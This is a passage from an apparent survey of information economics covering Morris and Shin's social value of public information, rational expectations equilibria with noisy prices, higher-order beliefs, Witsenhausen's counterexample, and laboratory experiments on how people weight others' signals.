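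Everyone sees a public signal y with precision τy, and each person also has a private signal s with precision τε. (The prior is so vague that it gets no weight.) Person i's best action is

xᵢ = (1 − r)Eᵢ[θ] + r·Eᵢ[x̄]

where x̄ is the average action and Eᵢ is her expectation given both signals. Suppose that everyone else puts a weight of w on the private signal and 1 − w on the public one. The private errors cancel out, so x̄ = wθ + (1 − w)y. Her estimate of θ gives her own signal the usual weight ξ = τε/(τy + τε), and her best action therefore gives it a weight of ξ(1 − r + rw). In equilibrium this has to equal w, so

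w = (1 − r)τε / [τy + (1 − r)τε]

In equilibrium, agents weight each signal in proportion to its precision, except that the precision of the private signal is first multiplied by 1 − r. With equal precisions and r = 0.5, the weight on the private signal falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If everyone else used 1/2, person i would want 0.375, and if they all used 0.375, she would want 0.344. Repeating this step approaches 1/3. Morris and Shin prove that there is no other equilibrium, linear or not.

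They also point out that prices in an island economy like Lucas's follow the same equation if θ is the money supply and producers compare their own price with the average price elsewhere. Then r is the slope of supply divided by the sum of the slopes of supply and demand.

The extra weight on the public signal is a problem for the group because everyone shares its error. The average squared distance between people's actions and θ is

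[τy + (1 − r)²τε] / [τy + (1 − r)τε]²

A slightly more precise public signal makes this larger when

τy < (2r − 1)(1 − r)τε

This can happen only if r is above 1/2. The table shows what happens when r = 0.75 and τε = 1:

| Precision of public signal | Equilibrium weight on private signal | Error variance in equilibrium | Error variance with the team's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
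| 0.125 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The best weight for the group on a public signal of precision 0.125 is 1/9, but the equilibrium weight is 1/3. People would be better off without the signal, though no one person gains by ignoring it. More precise private signals always help in this model, and so do more precise public signals when people have no private information.

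The damage is larger if only the average action matters. If 100 people each have a private signal as precise as the public signal and want their average action to be close to θ, each should give the private signal a weight of 0.99, because averaging cancels most of the private errors but none of the public error.

Morris and Shin drew a lesson for central banks and statistical offices, whose announcements are widely watched. They mention that Australia replaced its monthly trade figures with quarterly ones because officials thought noise in the monthly figures was making financial markets too volatile.

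### How often the harmful case arises

Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, kept the model unchanged and asked how often its condition for harm would hold. The factor (2r − 1)(1 − r) is at most 1/8, reached at r = 3/4. Making the public signal more precise can therefore do harm only if its error variance is more than eight times that of one person's private signal. Central banks spend far more on collecting and analysing data than any private forecaster, and Svensson cites evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts are more accurate than private ones. He also showed that having a public signal is better than having none whenever its precision exceeds (2r − 1)τε, which is always less than the precision of a private signal. He concluded that the model favours transparency.

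In a reply, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted both conclusions but noted that the second threshold is quite high when people care mostly about matching. At r = 0.95, the public signal has to be at least 90% as precise as a private one. They argued that shared errors, which the original model leaves out, are the more serious danger. A central bank that has shaped the market's opinion may see its own opinion reflected when it looks to the market for information.

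In their example, r is 0.5 and two people's private signals share part of their error. The bank can publish a signal with error variance 0.5 that contains some of the same shared error, or one with error variance 1 whose error is independent. The less accurate signal is better for the group because it leaves people's actions with an error variance of 0.347, compared with 0.389 for the more accurate one. This result depends on how much of the shared error the bank's data contain. Svensson points out that if the bank had collected and averaged private signals, the shared part would be half as large, and the best estimate it could then publish would lower the variance to 0.2.

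I find Svensson's arithmetic decisive for the original model, but a signal need not be public or private in the strict sense.

Chitiva and Hernández (2026), in *Platform-Induced Coordination*, study a social network whose platform decides who sees which posts. Users want to match one another, but each also has an ideal action that depends partly on her own type, such as her political leaning. In equilibrium, the weight a user gives a post rises with the size of its audience, because a widely read post also influences what others do. Hiding a small minority's posts can raise welfare compared with showing everyone every post, because those posts increase the welfare lost through the wish to conform, even though they help users estimate the state. This result depends on users not knowing how the platform chooses their feeds, and it disappears as the wish to match becomes weak.

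### When matching benefits everyone

Morris and Shin's finding that people lean too much on the public signal depends on the contest being zero-sum. Suppose we remove L̄ from the payoff, so that mismatches are a real loss to the group, as when colleagues use incompatible software. Nobody behaves differently, because no single person can affect L̄. But the team's best weight on the private signal becomes

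w = (1 − r)τε / [(1 + r)τy + (1 − r)τε]

With equal precisions and r = 0.5, the best weight on the private signal for the group is 1/4, but people use 1/3. They rely too little on the public signal, and a more precise public signal always makes the group better off.

George-Marios Angeletos and Alessandro Pavan analyzed such cases in general in 2007. They compare r, how strongly each person wants to follow the average action, with r*, how strongly the group would want her to follow it. Replacing r with r* in the formula for the weight gives the weight that is best for the group. In Morris and Shin's contest r* is 0, and with L̄ removed and r = 0.5 it is 2/3. People lean too much on public information when r is above r*, and too little when it is below.

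Both r and r* can be negative. In the market with a weight of 0.286, where firms produce less if they expect others to produce more, r is −0.5, so firms count private precision one and a half times. This is not an overreaction to private news, because r* is also −0.5 and the market's weights therefore equal the team's.

### Prices that reveal too much or too little

In these comparisons the public signal comes from outside. In *Endogenous Public Information and Welfare*, Vives (2011) instead makes the public signal a price that the players' own actions produce. Many small firms have the same unknown cost θ per unit, and each has a private signal about it. A firm that produces x pays θx + ½kx², and the price is a constant plus u − b·x̄, where u is random demand and x̄ is average output. Firms submit supply schedules, so they can respond to the price.

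A high price makes a firm want to sell more, but it also suggests that other firms have learned that costs are high. If demand is very noisy, the first effect is stronger and supply slopes upwards. If there is little noise, the second can win, and firms then offer less at a higher price. With b = k = τθ = τε = 1, the equilibrium and the team's solution compare as follows:

| Precision of demand noise τu | Change in a firm's supply when the price rises by 1 | Response to own cost signal, equilibrium | Response to own cost signal, team |
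| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.66 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 100 | −0.55 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

In the first row, firms react too strongly to their own signals, and the price reveals too much. When costs are high, their cuts in output raise the price, which leads other firms to produce more just when production is expensive, and no firm takes this effect into account. In the last row, other firms take the higher price as a sign of high costs and cut their output. The group benefits from those cuts, so stronger responses to private signals would help. If the public information came from outside the market, the market outcome would match the team's solution in every row.

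When firms gain from one another's actions, as when their investments make each other more profitable, a high price or high activity is good news on both counts. Vives finds that people then always respond too little to their private signals. Angeletos and Pavan, who judged such cases by the players' own payoffs, found the opposite when public information comes from outside the group.

### Estimates of estimates

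Anyone who wants to match the average action has to estimate other people's estimates, and their estimates of other people's estimates. If the public and private signals are again equally precise, a person who sees a public signal of 100 and a private signal of 104 estimates θ at 102. Other people's private signals are centred on θ, so she expects their average estimate to be 101, halfway between 102 and the public signal. She expects their average estimate of the average estimate to be 100.5. Each further step halves the distance to the public signal.

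A person's expectation today of her own later expectation is just her expectation today. Morris and Shin show that average expectations across people do not follow this rule, which accounts for the extra weight on public information. Person i's best action is a weighted sum of the whole series of expectations, with weights 1 − r, (1 − r)r, (1 − r)r² and so on. With r = 0.5 the sum is 101.33, which matches the private weight of 1/3 found above. The drift towards public information does not depend on normal distributions. Morris and Shin also mention Michael Woodford's argument that the slow movement of these higher-order beliefs can explain why many economic series are so persistent.

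Franklin Allen, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the idea to share prices in 2006. Traders in their model hold an asset only briefly, so they care about the price the next generation will pay. Suppose that the public estimate is 100, the asset is really worth 108, and private and public precisions are equal. If we ignore risk and what traders learn from the price, the last generation's average valuation is 104, because it collects the payoff itself. The generation before estimates, on average, that the last one will pay 102. One generation earlier, the price is 101. Traders who held the asset to the end would value it at 104 on average in every generation. The pull towards public information remains when traders also learn from noisy prices.

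The series of estimates becomes harder to handle when the state keeps changing. In 1983, Robert Townsend described firms that forecast a persistent shift in demand while seeing different prices. Each firm's output depends on its forecast, so the others have to forecast that forecast, and so on. Past information stays useful, and the list of quantities a firm has to track is infinite. Townsend shortened the list by assuming that shocks become public after a fixed number of periods. Joseph Pearlman and Thomas Sargent showed in 2005 that the problem does not arise in one of his models, because prices lead everyone to the same forecast.

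Later work found two ways to handle the cases where the infinite regress of beliefs about others' beliefs does arise. Kristoffer Nimark's method keeps only the first several layers, since each layer matters less than the one before. With r = 0.5, for example, all the layers after the tenth have a total weight of about 0.1%. Zhen Huo and Marcelo Pedroni showed in 2020 that the layers need not be computed, because the equilibrium is the same as the forecast of a single person who wants only to estimate θ but overstates the private noise in her signals, multiplying its precision by 1 − r. Morris and Shin's rule thus carries over to signals that arrive over time.

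## What the linear form depends on

Almost every equilibrium so far came from guessing that actions and prices are weighted sums and then matching coefficients. This procedure finds a linear equilibrium if there is one, but it cannot rule out nonlinear equilibria, and it does not show that a group does best with linear rules.

### Markets with no equilibrium

David Kreps showed in 1977 that a market may have no rational expectations equilibrium. For example, suppose Anna makes umbrellas and Ben makes sunglasses, and both buy their plastic from a fixed supply of 100 kilos. If rain is coming, Anna spends 200 on plastic, and Ben would spend 100 if he knew. If sun is coming, Anna spends 100, and Ben would spend 200 if he knew. Only Anna has seen the forecast, and without it Ben spends 150.

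If Ben can infer the forecast from the price, the two of them spend a total of 300 whether the forecast is rain or sun. The price is then always 3, so he can't infer the forecast from it. If he can't infer the forecast from the price, total spending is 350 before rain and 250 before sun. The price is then 3.50 or 2.50, so he can infer the forecast from it. Both assumptions lead to a contradiction, so no rational expectations equilibrium exists.

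The example works only because fully informed buyers happen to produce the same price in both kinds of weather. If Anna spent 210 before rain, the informed price would be 3.10 before rain and 3.00 otherwise. Ben could then infer the weather from the price, and these prices would be an equilibrium.

Roy Radner turned this observation into a general theorem in 1979. His argument starts with the prices that would clear the market for each combination of signals if everyone knew all the signals. If these prices all differ, each one reveals its combination, so everyone does know all the signals and the prices are an equilibrium. With finitely many signals, only finitely many pairs of prices could be equal, and almost any small change in tastes or endowments would make the prices in such a pair differ. A fully revealing equilibrium therefore exists for almost all economies, meaning that an economy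 drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception.

This theorem does not cover normal signals because they can take infinitely many values, and a price that varies continuously with the signals cannot have a different value for every pair of them. Grossman's price reveals everything only because the average signal, a single number, is sufficient for estimating θ. Radner's theorem, like Grossman's model, has the weakness that it does not explain how the signals get into the price.

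### One continuous price, and many with jumps

The noisy markets of Hellwig and of Grossman and Stiglitz always have a linear equilibrium. Pálvölgyi and Venter (2015) prove in *Multiple Equilibria in Noisy Rational Expectations Economies* that, in Grossman and Stiglitz's market, the linear equilibrium is the only one whose price depends continuously on the signal and the noise.

Their proof makes no guess about the price. Traders who bought the signal all see the same s and learn nothing from the price, so their demand is a·s plus a term that depends only on the price. The demand of the uninformed also depends only on the price. For the market to clear, μa·s + u must equal some function of the price alone. So under any price rule, anyone who sees the price can work out

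ẑ = s + u/(μa)

The remaining question is whether the price could reveal more than ẑ. Suppose ẑ is 100 in two situations, but the price is 99 in the first, where the signal is bad and noise traders are buying, and 101 in the second, where the signal is good and noise traders are selling. If s and u change gradually from the first situation to the second while ẑ stays at 100, a continuous price must equal 100 somewhere along the way. It must also equal 100 somewhere along a second path between the two situations, on which ẑ differs from 100 everywhere except at the endpoints. A price of 100 would then occur with two different values of ẑ, which is impossible because every price must reveal exactly one. A continuous price can therefore depend only on ẑ. The uninformed then have normal beliefs and linear demands, so the price is linear too.

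If the price may jump, the detour argument fails, and Pálvölgyi and Venter construct other equilibria. They pick any number D and let the price be above D exactly when it would be above D if everyone knew s. The uninformed can still infer ẑ from the price, but they also learn something about s from whether the price is above D.

Take the earlier example of Grossman and Stiglitz's market, where 60% of traders buy the signal, with a prior mean of 100 and D = 100. Suppose ẑ is 100. In the linear equilibrium the price is 100 and the uninformed estimate θ at 100. In the new equilibrium, the outcome depends on what lies behind ẑ:

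| | Price | Estimate of the uninformed | Their order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal above 100, noise traders sell | 100.09 | 100.25 | Buy 0.34 shares |
| Signal below 100, noise traders buy | 99.91 | 99.75 | Sell 0.34 shares |

The uninformed infer a good signal from a price just above 100, so they buy, and their buying keeps the price above 100. Their beliefs are correct given how the price forms. A slightly higher price makes them want more shares, which never happens in the linear equilibrium, and raises their expected profit. Past price rises can therefore predict further gains, as they sometimes do in real markets. The jump of 0.18 is the smallest in this equilibrium, and jumps grow without limit as ẑ moves away from 100.

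The construction can use more than one value of D. If it uses many closely spaced values, the uninformed can infer from the price which narrow band s lies in. They then learn the signal almost exactly despite the noise, so nobody would want to pay for it, and the paradox that noise traders were supposed to remove returns.

The construction also works in Hellwig's market, where everyone has a different signal. There the price can be above D exactly when the asset is worth more than D. But Pálvölgyi and Venter could not prove that the linear equilibrium is the only continuous one there. Their uniqueness proof needs traders whose demand does not depend on the price rule, and in Hellwig's market everybody learns from the price.

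These equilibria satisfy the definition but are less convincing as descriptions of a market. D has no connection to anything in the economy, so all traders would somehow have to settle on the same number. It is also hard to see how trading could produce such prices. Suppose s is 100.5 and noise traders sell 0.6 shares per trader, or s is 99.5 and they buy 0.6. In both cases ẑ is 100, total orders are the same at every price, and both 100.09 and 99.91 clear the market. An auctioneer who sees only total orders cannot know which of the two prices to announce, much as Grossman's auctioneer had no reason to prefer one price to another.

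### More than one set of linear weights

Some markets have several linear equilibria, so assuming linear rules does not determine which weights traders will use. Manzano and Vives (2010), in *Public and private learning from prices, strategic substitutability and complementarity*, attribute the multiplicity to traders' private information about the noise.

As in Diamond and Verrecchia's market, the noise comes from the shares traders already own, but now the average holding is random too. A trader's own holding is then a clue to everyone else's. If she starts with many shares, others probably do too, and their selling to reduce risk is probably lowering the price for reasons unrelated to θ. She therefore raises her estimate of θ and sells less than she otherwise would.

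Let h be the number of shares a trader sells for each extra share she starts with, and let τη be the precision of her holding as a reading of the average. Traders still respond to their signals with a = τε/ρ. If others sell h, the price reveals θ minus h/a times the average holding. Her own holding lets her correct for part of that noise, and her best response is to sell 1 − aτη/(ρh). In equilibrium this equals h, so

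h(1 − h) = aτη/ρ

The left side is never more than 1/4. With the parameters used for Hellwig's market (ρ = 2, τε = 4, τθ = τu = 1, so a = 2), the right side equals τη. If τη is 0.2, the equation has two solutions, h = 0.72 and h = 0.28. Price informativeness is 8.6 at h = 0.72 and 53 at h = 0.28, where traders bring much less noise into the market. If traders learn nothing about the average from holdings, h is 1 and informativeness is 5, as before.

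Both solutions are self-consistent. When others sell little of what they hold, the price contains little noise, so a trader's clue about the noise lets her estimate θ very accurately, and she too sells little. If τη is above 0.25, this feedback is so strong that no linear equilibrium exists.

Repeated best responses help choose between the two equilibria. If traders first assume that others sell every extra share, their best responses are 0.8, 0.75, 0.733 and so on, approaching 0.72. If they start slightly above or below 0.28, their responses move away from it and eventually settle at 0.72 too. Manzano and Vives call the 0.28 equilibrium unstable for this reason.

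They then let the errors in traders' signals be correlated. A linear equilibrium now always exists, because even all the signals together no longer reveal θ, which limits the feedback, and there can be up to three. With τη = 0.2 and a correlation of 0.005, the three equilibria have informativeness 8.2, 75 and 633, and only the middle one is unstable. With a correlation of 0.01, only one equilibrium remains, with informativeness 7.8. If traders have no private clue about the noise, there is exactly one linear equilibrium at any correlation, so correlated errors alone do not cause the multiplicity.

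In the unstable equilibria, the price also becomes less informative and signals become more valuable when more traders acquire them. In the stable equilibria with correlated errors, Grossman and Stiglitz's result holds, and each signal purchase makes the next one less attractive.

Matching coefficients can also produce more solutions than there are equilibria. Kuhle (2024), in *Information Aggregation in Markets with Analysts, Experts, and Chatbots*, studies traders who all read the same analyst's report, θ plus an error e. Each trader has her own signal and interprets the report slightly differently. The price then reveals θ + g·e + b·u, where g measures how much of the analyst's error gets into the price. Matching coefficients gives a cubic equation for g, which can have three positive solutions.

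Only one of these solutions is an equilibrium. Kuhle proves that g must be smaller than the weight a trader would give her reading of the report if she combined it only with her own signal. Exactly one solution lies in that range, and the others would require b² to be negative. Suppose the signal, the report and each trader's reading of the report all have errors of variance 1, with ρ = 2 and τu = 1. Then g must be below 1/3, and its value is 0.30. The price measures θ with precision 0.49, compared with 0.25 if there were no report, so the report helps even though part of its error enters the price.

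The same cubic applies if a chatbot replaces the analyst and gives everyone an answer with a common error. In Kuhle's main case, a single chatbot learns θ exactly from the questions traders ask, so the common error disappears, g is zero, and the precision of the price rises to 1. This is a strong assumption because it requires traders' questions to reveal their private signals.

### Payoffs that are not normal

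Bradyn Breon-Drish showed in 2015 that a noisy market can remain solvable when the payoff is not normal. In the earlier example, the asset is worth 90 or 110 with equal probability, and the signal's error has variance 100. The best estimate of the asset's value is not linear in the signal, but the log-odds of the two values (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) equal 20τε(s − 100), which is linear.

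A CARA trader's demand for an asset worth either 90 or 110 is the difference between her log-odds on the higher value and the log-odds implied by the price, divided by 20ρ. A price of 105, for example, implies a probability of 3/4 that the asset is worth 110. Her log-odds rise by 20τε per unit of the signal, so the signal's coefficient in her demand is 20τε/(20ρ) = τε/ρ, as in the normal case. Her estimate of the asset's value is nonlinear in the signal, but her demand is linear because her uncertainty also changes with the signal and the two effects cancel.

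Total orders therefore still reveal θ plus noise, and traders can still combine this reading with their signals. Only the price itself is nonlinear. If ρ is 0.01 and the noise orders have variance 100 per trader, a is 1 and the price is

p = 90 + 20 / (1 + exp[−0.4(ẑ − 100)])

The price rises by 3.8 when ẑ rises from 100 to 102, but by only 0.35 when ẑ rises from 110 to 120, because the price can never exceed 110.

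Breon-Drish's results cover the exponential family of distributions, for which informed traders' CARA demand is a term in the signal plus a term in the price. He also found conditions under which only one continuous equilibrium exists. Pálvölgyi and Venter's detour argument gives the same uniqueness result more simply, because it requires only that demand have this additive form.

Chabakauri, Yuan and Zachariadis (2015), in *Multi-Asset Noisy Rational Expectations Equilibrium with Contingent Claims*, extend this approach to markets with options and other derivatives. If informed traders can already bet on all their news through a stock, and noise traders' orders are independent across markets, adding derivatives reveals nothing new. Grossman and Stiglitz warned that an extra security could reveal everything, but the security in their example had no noise traders of its own.

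### Preferences other than CARA

If the payoff need not be normal, the linear form must depend largely on CARA preferences. In *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*, Matthijs Breugem argues that CARA preferences are also why economists need noise traders. In his model, an asset in zero net supply pays either 1 or 0 with equal probability, and there are no random orders. At least three groups of traders each see a signal with a normal error.

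Independent pieces of evidence combine by adding their log-odds, so the sum of the groups' log-odds contains everything the traders jointly know. Suppose first that traders ignore what they could learn from the price. CARA traders' demands are proportional to the gap between their log-odds and the price's. If they are equally risk averse, the market clears where the price's log-odds equal the average of theirs, and anyone can recover the sum from that average.

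Traders with logarithmic utility, who take larger risks when they are richer, behave differently. Their demand is proportional to the gap between their probability and the price, so the price is the average of their probabilities. If three equally rich traders all have log-odds of 0, the price is 0.5. If their log-odds are 4, −2 and −2, the combined evidence is the same, but the price is 0.41. An observer cannot recover the joint evidence from such a price. (The preliminary version of May 2026 uses log-odds of δ, −δ and 0 to make this point. That example fails, because symmetry keeps the price at 0.5, but the conclusion is correct.)

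Breugem proves that among smooth, risk-averse utility functions, only CARA makes demand for this asset proportional to the gap in log-odds. The proof covers demand but not rational expectations equilibrium, where traders also learn from the price. For that case he computes an equilibrium numerically, with three groups and a grid of possible signals.

In one computed case, two groups' own signals suggest a probability of 0.88 and the third's suggests 0.12, while all the evidence together implies 0.88. The equilibrium price is 0.79, and after seeing it the third group raises its estimate only to 0.67. Over all possible signals, the price leaves about 9% of the variation in the joint evidence unexplained when traders' relative risk aversion is 0.5, 5% when it is 1 and 2% when it is 4. These percentages are not yet settled, since for a risk aversion of 2 the paper reports 2.5% on one grid and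 7.9% on a coarser one.

A fully revealing equilibrium also exists whatever the traders' preferences are. If the price equals the probability implied by all the evidence, everyone agrees with it, nobody wants to trade, and a market with zero net supply clears. Full revelation therefore does not require CARA. Breugem acknowledges the fully revealing equilibrium, and his computations suggest that other preferences allow a second one, in which the price reveals less and signals keep some value.

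He argues that the second equilibrium is the relevant one because a market with noise approaches it as the noise disappears. But his proof assumes that the noisy equilibrium is unique and changes continuously as the noise vanishes, which nobody has shown for this market. A better reason may be that, as in Grossman's market, traders who submit the same empty orders whatever they know cannot produce a fully revealing price. The result also depends on the binary payoff. A normal payoff can be negative without limit, which rules out logarithmic utility, so the result does not carry over directly to the Gaussian models.

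### When a nonlinear rule does better

Even when a linear equilibrium exists, it may not be the best a group can do. Hans Witsenhausen's 1968 example has two people, Anna and Ben. Anna sees a number x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. She can move it to any number, with a penalty of 0.04 times the square of the distance. Ben sees the moved number with a normal error of variance 1 and has to estimate it. Both want to minimise the sum of Anna's penalty and Ben's squared error.

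Suppose Anna uses a linear rule with an average of zero, which means multiplying x by a constant. Multiplying by 0.96 leaves x almost unchanged, so her penalty is close to zero, but Ben's error variance is nearly 1. Multiplying by 0.04 shrinks x almost to zero, which makes Ben's task easy but gives her a penalty of 0.92. The total is 0.96 in both cases, and no other linear rule does better.

If Anna moves x to 5 when it is positive and to −5 when it is negative, her average loss is 0.40. Ben then has to distinguish only two values, which are ten units apart, and his error has a standard deviation of 1. He almost always knows which value it is, so the total is 0.40. Later searches found staircase-shaped rules with several steps that lower the total to about 0.17.

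A linear rule keeps every possible value of x distinct, even values so close together that Ben's error prevents him from telling them apart. Rounding removes these small differences and makes the remaining ones large enough for him to detect reliably.

Radner's theorem that linear rules are best for a team assumes that no member's action changes what another member observes. Under that assumption, the expected loss is convex in all the rules jointly, so a set of rules that no member can improve alone is the best set overall. The theorem does not apply here because Anna's action changes what Ben sees. Anna's best reply to Ben's best linear estimate is linear, and Ben's best reply to a linear rule is also linear. These linear rules therefore form an equilibrium, but Anna and Ben could cut their loss by more than half if they changed both rules at once.

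Most settings in which people learn from one another share this feature. A trader's order affects the price others read, and an early member of a crowd affects the record later members see. Nonlinear rules might therefore do better there too.

The same uncertainty remains in models of deliberate communication. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, analyse a manager who reports on a company's value and incurs a cost both for departing from the literal truth and for misleading the reader. They find exactly one linear equilibrium in which a higher report raises the reader's estimate, and repeated best responses lead to it. They do not establish whether a system that combines rounded and exact reports could work better. In their numerical comparisons, some linear equilibrium is always better for the manager and conveys more information than an equilibrium in which literal lies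 carry no cost and the manager reports only a range.

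## What experiments show about the weights people use

The equilibrium weights described so far assume that people know how precise every source is and calculate without error. Laboratory experiments have tested how close real people come to these weights. None of the experiments below uses normal distributions. The hidden state is one of two or three values, or the number of red balls in an urn, and many of the signals are draws of coloured balls.

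Researchers estimate how much weight a person gives a signal by raising its probability in Bayes' rule to a power ω, which equals 1 for someone who follows the rule exactly. For a normal signal, this multiplies the precision by ω, so the results can still be expressed as precisions. If Anna gives her own signal of 104 a weight of 1 and Ben's signal of 98 a weight of 0.5, she treats his error variance as 2 instead of 1. With the same prior as before, she estimates 101.7 instead of 100.9.

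### Stating an estimate after others

In *Information redundancy neglect versus overconfidence*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2018) had 119 students in London make estimates one after another, in groups of ten or four. A computer set the value of a good at 0 or 100 with equal probability. Each student saw a ball whose colour indicated the true value about 70% of the time, and stated how likely the value was to be 100. From the second student on, each gave one estimate after seeing the earlier students' final estimates and another after also seeing her own ball.

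Students could state any number between 0 and 100, so a rational student can work out each earlier ball from the estimates, as Clara did with Ben's announcement. All the balls then get a weight of 1. Angrisani and colleagues compared this benchmark with two mistakes. Students who neglect repetition behave like the naive crowd of Eyster and Rabin, so the oldest balls count several times. Overconfident students recover the balls correctly but trust other people's balls less than their own, by the same factor k for each. The fourth student's weights would be:

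| | First student's ball | Second student's ball | Third student's ball | Own ball |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neglects repetition | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Overconfident | k | k | k | 1 |

Suppose the first two students see balls that favour 100 and the third sees a ball that favours 0. A rational third student states 70, a student who neglects repetition states 84, and an overconfident student with k = 0.5 states 50.

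The median student's weights fit the overconfident pattern. Early balls got no more weight than late ones, and the weight on each predecessor's ball was about 0.49 when estimated as a single value for all positions. Separate estimates for each position ranged from 0.36 to 0.67. Statistical tests rejected both equal weights of 1 and the pattern of repetition neglect at every position. The weight on a student's own ball was close to 1, but higher for students in the tenth position.

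The word "overconfidence" is a little misleading, because the first students, who had only their own ball to go on, weighted it correctly. The mistake was that later students put too little weight on other people's balls. Some discount is reasonable, since predecessors make mistakes. But students moved their estimates in the wrong direction only 6% of the time, which by itself justifies a weight of about 0.87. A weight of 0.49 would be right if they misread about one ball in four.

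Another 30 students received a sequence of balls with no predecessors and gave all the balls equal weights, close to 1 apart from some extreme answers after four balls of the same colour. The problem is therefore not a general inability to combine evidence either.

Discounting everyone equally does fairly little harm. Students earned 96% of what rational play would have paid in the first position and around 90% in the last positions. The harm is also small with normal signals. If ten people with no prior and independent signals of variance 1 act in turn, the tenth can reach an error variance of 0.1. Giving all nine predecessors half weight raises it to 0.107, while ignoring that later actions repeat the information in earlier ones raises it to 0.33.

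Other experiments disagree about both mistakes. Kübler and Weizsäcker found in 2004 that participants in a yes-or-no experiment overlooked how much their predecessors had relied on earlier choices. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker later gave participants the easier task of adding up their own and their predecessors' numbers. Many choices matched the rational prediction exactly, and the researchers found no overconfidence of this kind. Angrisani and colleagues suspect that people trust their predecessors more when the task is easy. Their own students saw every earlier estimate in order, whereas people who hear the same friends repeatedly in a network find it harder to keep track of repetition, so these results do not rule out naive averaging in networks.

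### Watching a partner draw from the urn

Students who discount an estimate may doubt that the other person reasoned well. Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, removed this reason by sharing signals instead of estimates. Participants guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. They knew that the number was equally likely to be anything from 4 to 16, and they lost money for each ball their guess was off. They had two sets of draws to go on, each with one, five or nine draws. In some rounds a participant made both sets herself, and in others a partner made one.

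In the first experiment, with 500 adults in Chennai, partners could talk freely and split their earnings equally, so they had an incentive to share what they knew. When a participant drew the second set herself, each additional red ball (net of white ones) raised her guess by 0.52. When her partner drew it and they discussed it, her guess rose by 0.24, or 54% less. A Bayesian who maximises expected earnings would have raised the guess by about 0.72.

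Poor communication can't explain the gap, which grew to 87% when the experimenter told participants exactly what their partner had drawn, and was still 46% when the partners then discussed it. An extra draw of her own raised a participant's expected earnings by 3.31 rupees, while an extra draw by her partner raised them by 0.57.

To test whether distrust explained the gap, the second experiment had partners sit side by side and watch each other draw, so neither had to rely on a report. Participants still responded 41% less to their partner's draws than to their own. The estimated weight on their own draws was 1.51, more than a Bayesian would give, and the weight on their partner's was 60% lower. The gap remained when the order of the draws changed and when the stakes were raised by half. The pandemic stopped this experiment at 292 of the planned 800 participants, so the estimates for single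 treatments are imprecise. Two of the smaller gaps (38% when participants heard their partner's draws one by one, and 43% when they had not yet made a guess of their own) could be due to chance.

The third experiment, online with 4,489 people in the United States and Britain, found a much smaller gap of 17%. Doubling the stakes didn't change it, and neither did telling participants that their partner would make no guesses, which removed any sense of competition. Of the participants, 77% said they had treated both sets of draws alike, yet these people responded 15% less to their partner's draws than to their own.

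Effort seems to matter. Participants normally clicked a button to produce each of their own draws. When all the draws appeared on the screen without clicking, labelled "your" or "partner's", the gap shrank to 4%, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap is still significant in a more detailed model of the same guesses that accounts for the number of draws and random errors. Memory explains at most part of the gap, because participants who remembered both sets perfectly still gave their partner's draws 9% less weight than their own.

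### Choosing between two options

Most experiments on learning from others copy the restaurant example, in which people choose in turn between two options. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 of them and compared participants' choices with those that would have earned the most, given how the other participants actually behaved. People should contradict their own signal as soon as the odds that it is wrong exceed 1:1. The average participant did so only when the odds exceeded 2:1, and when following others would have earned more than following their own signal, participants chose wrongly most of the time.

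Hanson reports in *The Wisdom Of Others* that the data set contains 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants. He suggests that people avoid copying others because it makes them look unsure of their own judgement. That may matter in daily life, but it probably doesn't explain the results of the online urn experiment, because partners could not communicate.

Part of the bias came from Weizsäcker's method. He estimated from the data how often contradicting one's signal would have been right in each situation. This estimate depends on which states and signals happened to come up, although the experimenters had told participants the true probabilities. Ziegelmeyer, March and colleagues simulated players who have correct beliefs and sometimes make mistakes in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (2012). By Weizsäcker's method, even these players seemed too reluctant to contradict their signals.

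They then repeated the analysis with the true probabilities, on a data set that overlaps with his by about 95%:

| | Weizsäcker's method | With true probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that one's own signal is wrong at which half of participants contradict it | 68% | 61% |
| Correct choices when following others pays | 44% | 60% |

The first row should be 50%, so participants were still biased towards their own signal, and they chose correctly 92% of the time when following it was the better choice. But they earned 87% of the possible amount when they should have followed others, compared with 93% when they should have followed their own signal. In a single experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same three researchers found hardly any bias.

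These thresholds imply weights. If a private signal is right two times out of three, someone who contradicts it only at odds of 2:1 behaves as if she gave other people's choices half the correct weight, which is almost exactly what Angrisani and colleagues found. The corrected threshold of 61% implies about 0.6 of the correct weight.

### Prices in laboratory markets

In *Efficiency of Experimental Security Markets with Insider Information* (1982), Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder tested whether traders learn from prices in a market where only some traders knew which state had occurred. According to Banks, in *Price-conveyed Information versus Observed Insider Behavior*, the market had three possible states and one asset, which was worth different amounts to three types of trader. After some repetition, prices moved immediately to nearly the level that would hold if everybody were informed.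 Insiders earned about as much as everyone else, as in a fully revealing equilibrium.

It is harder for a market to combine pieces of information that different people hold. Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, ran three series of such markets, for which the theory made identical predictions. Prices combined the information when all traders valued the asset alike, and when there was a separate security for each state. They combined very little of it when a single asset was worth different amounts to different traders. A high price could then mean either good news or a buyer who valued the asset highly in any state, and traders did not tell the two apart.

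Evidence from the successful experiments may be weaker than it looked. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, in *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, could not replicate the 1988 result. They estimated a very low probability that rational expectations described those markets better than a model in which traders use only their own information. They found that prices combined information reliably in a modified design, but concluded that this happens only in limited circumstances.

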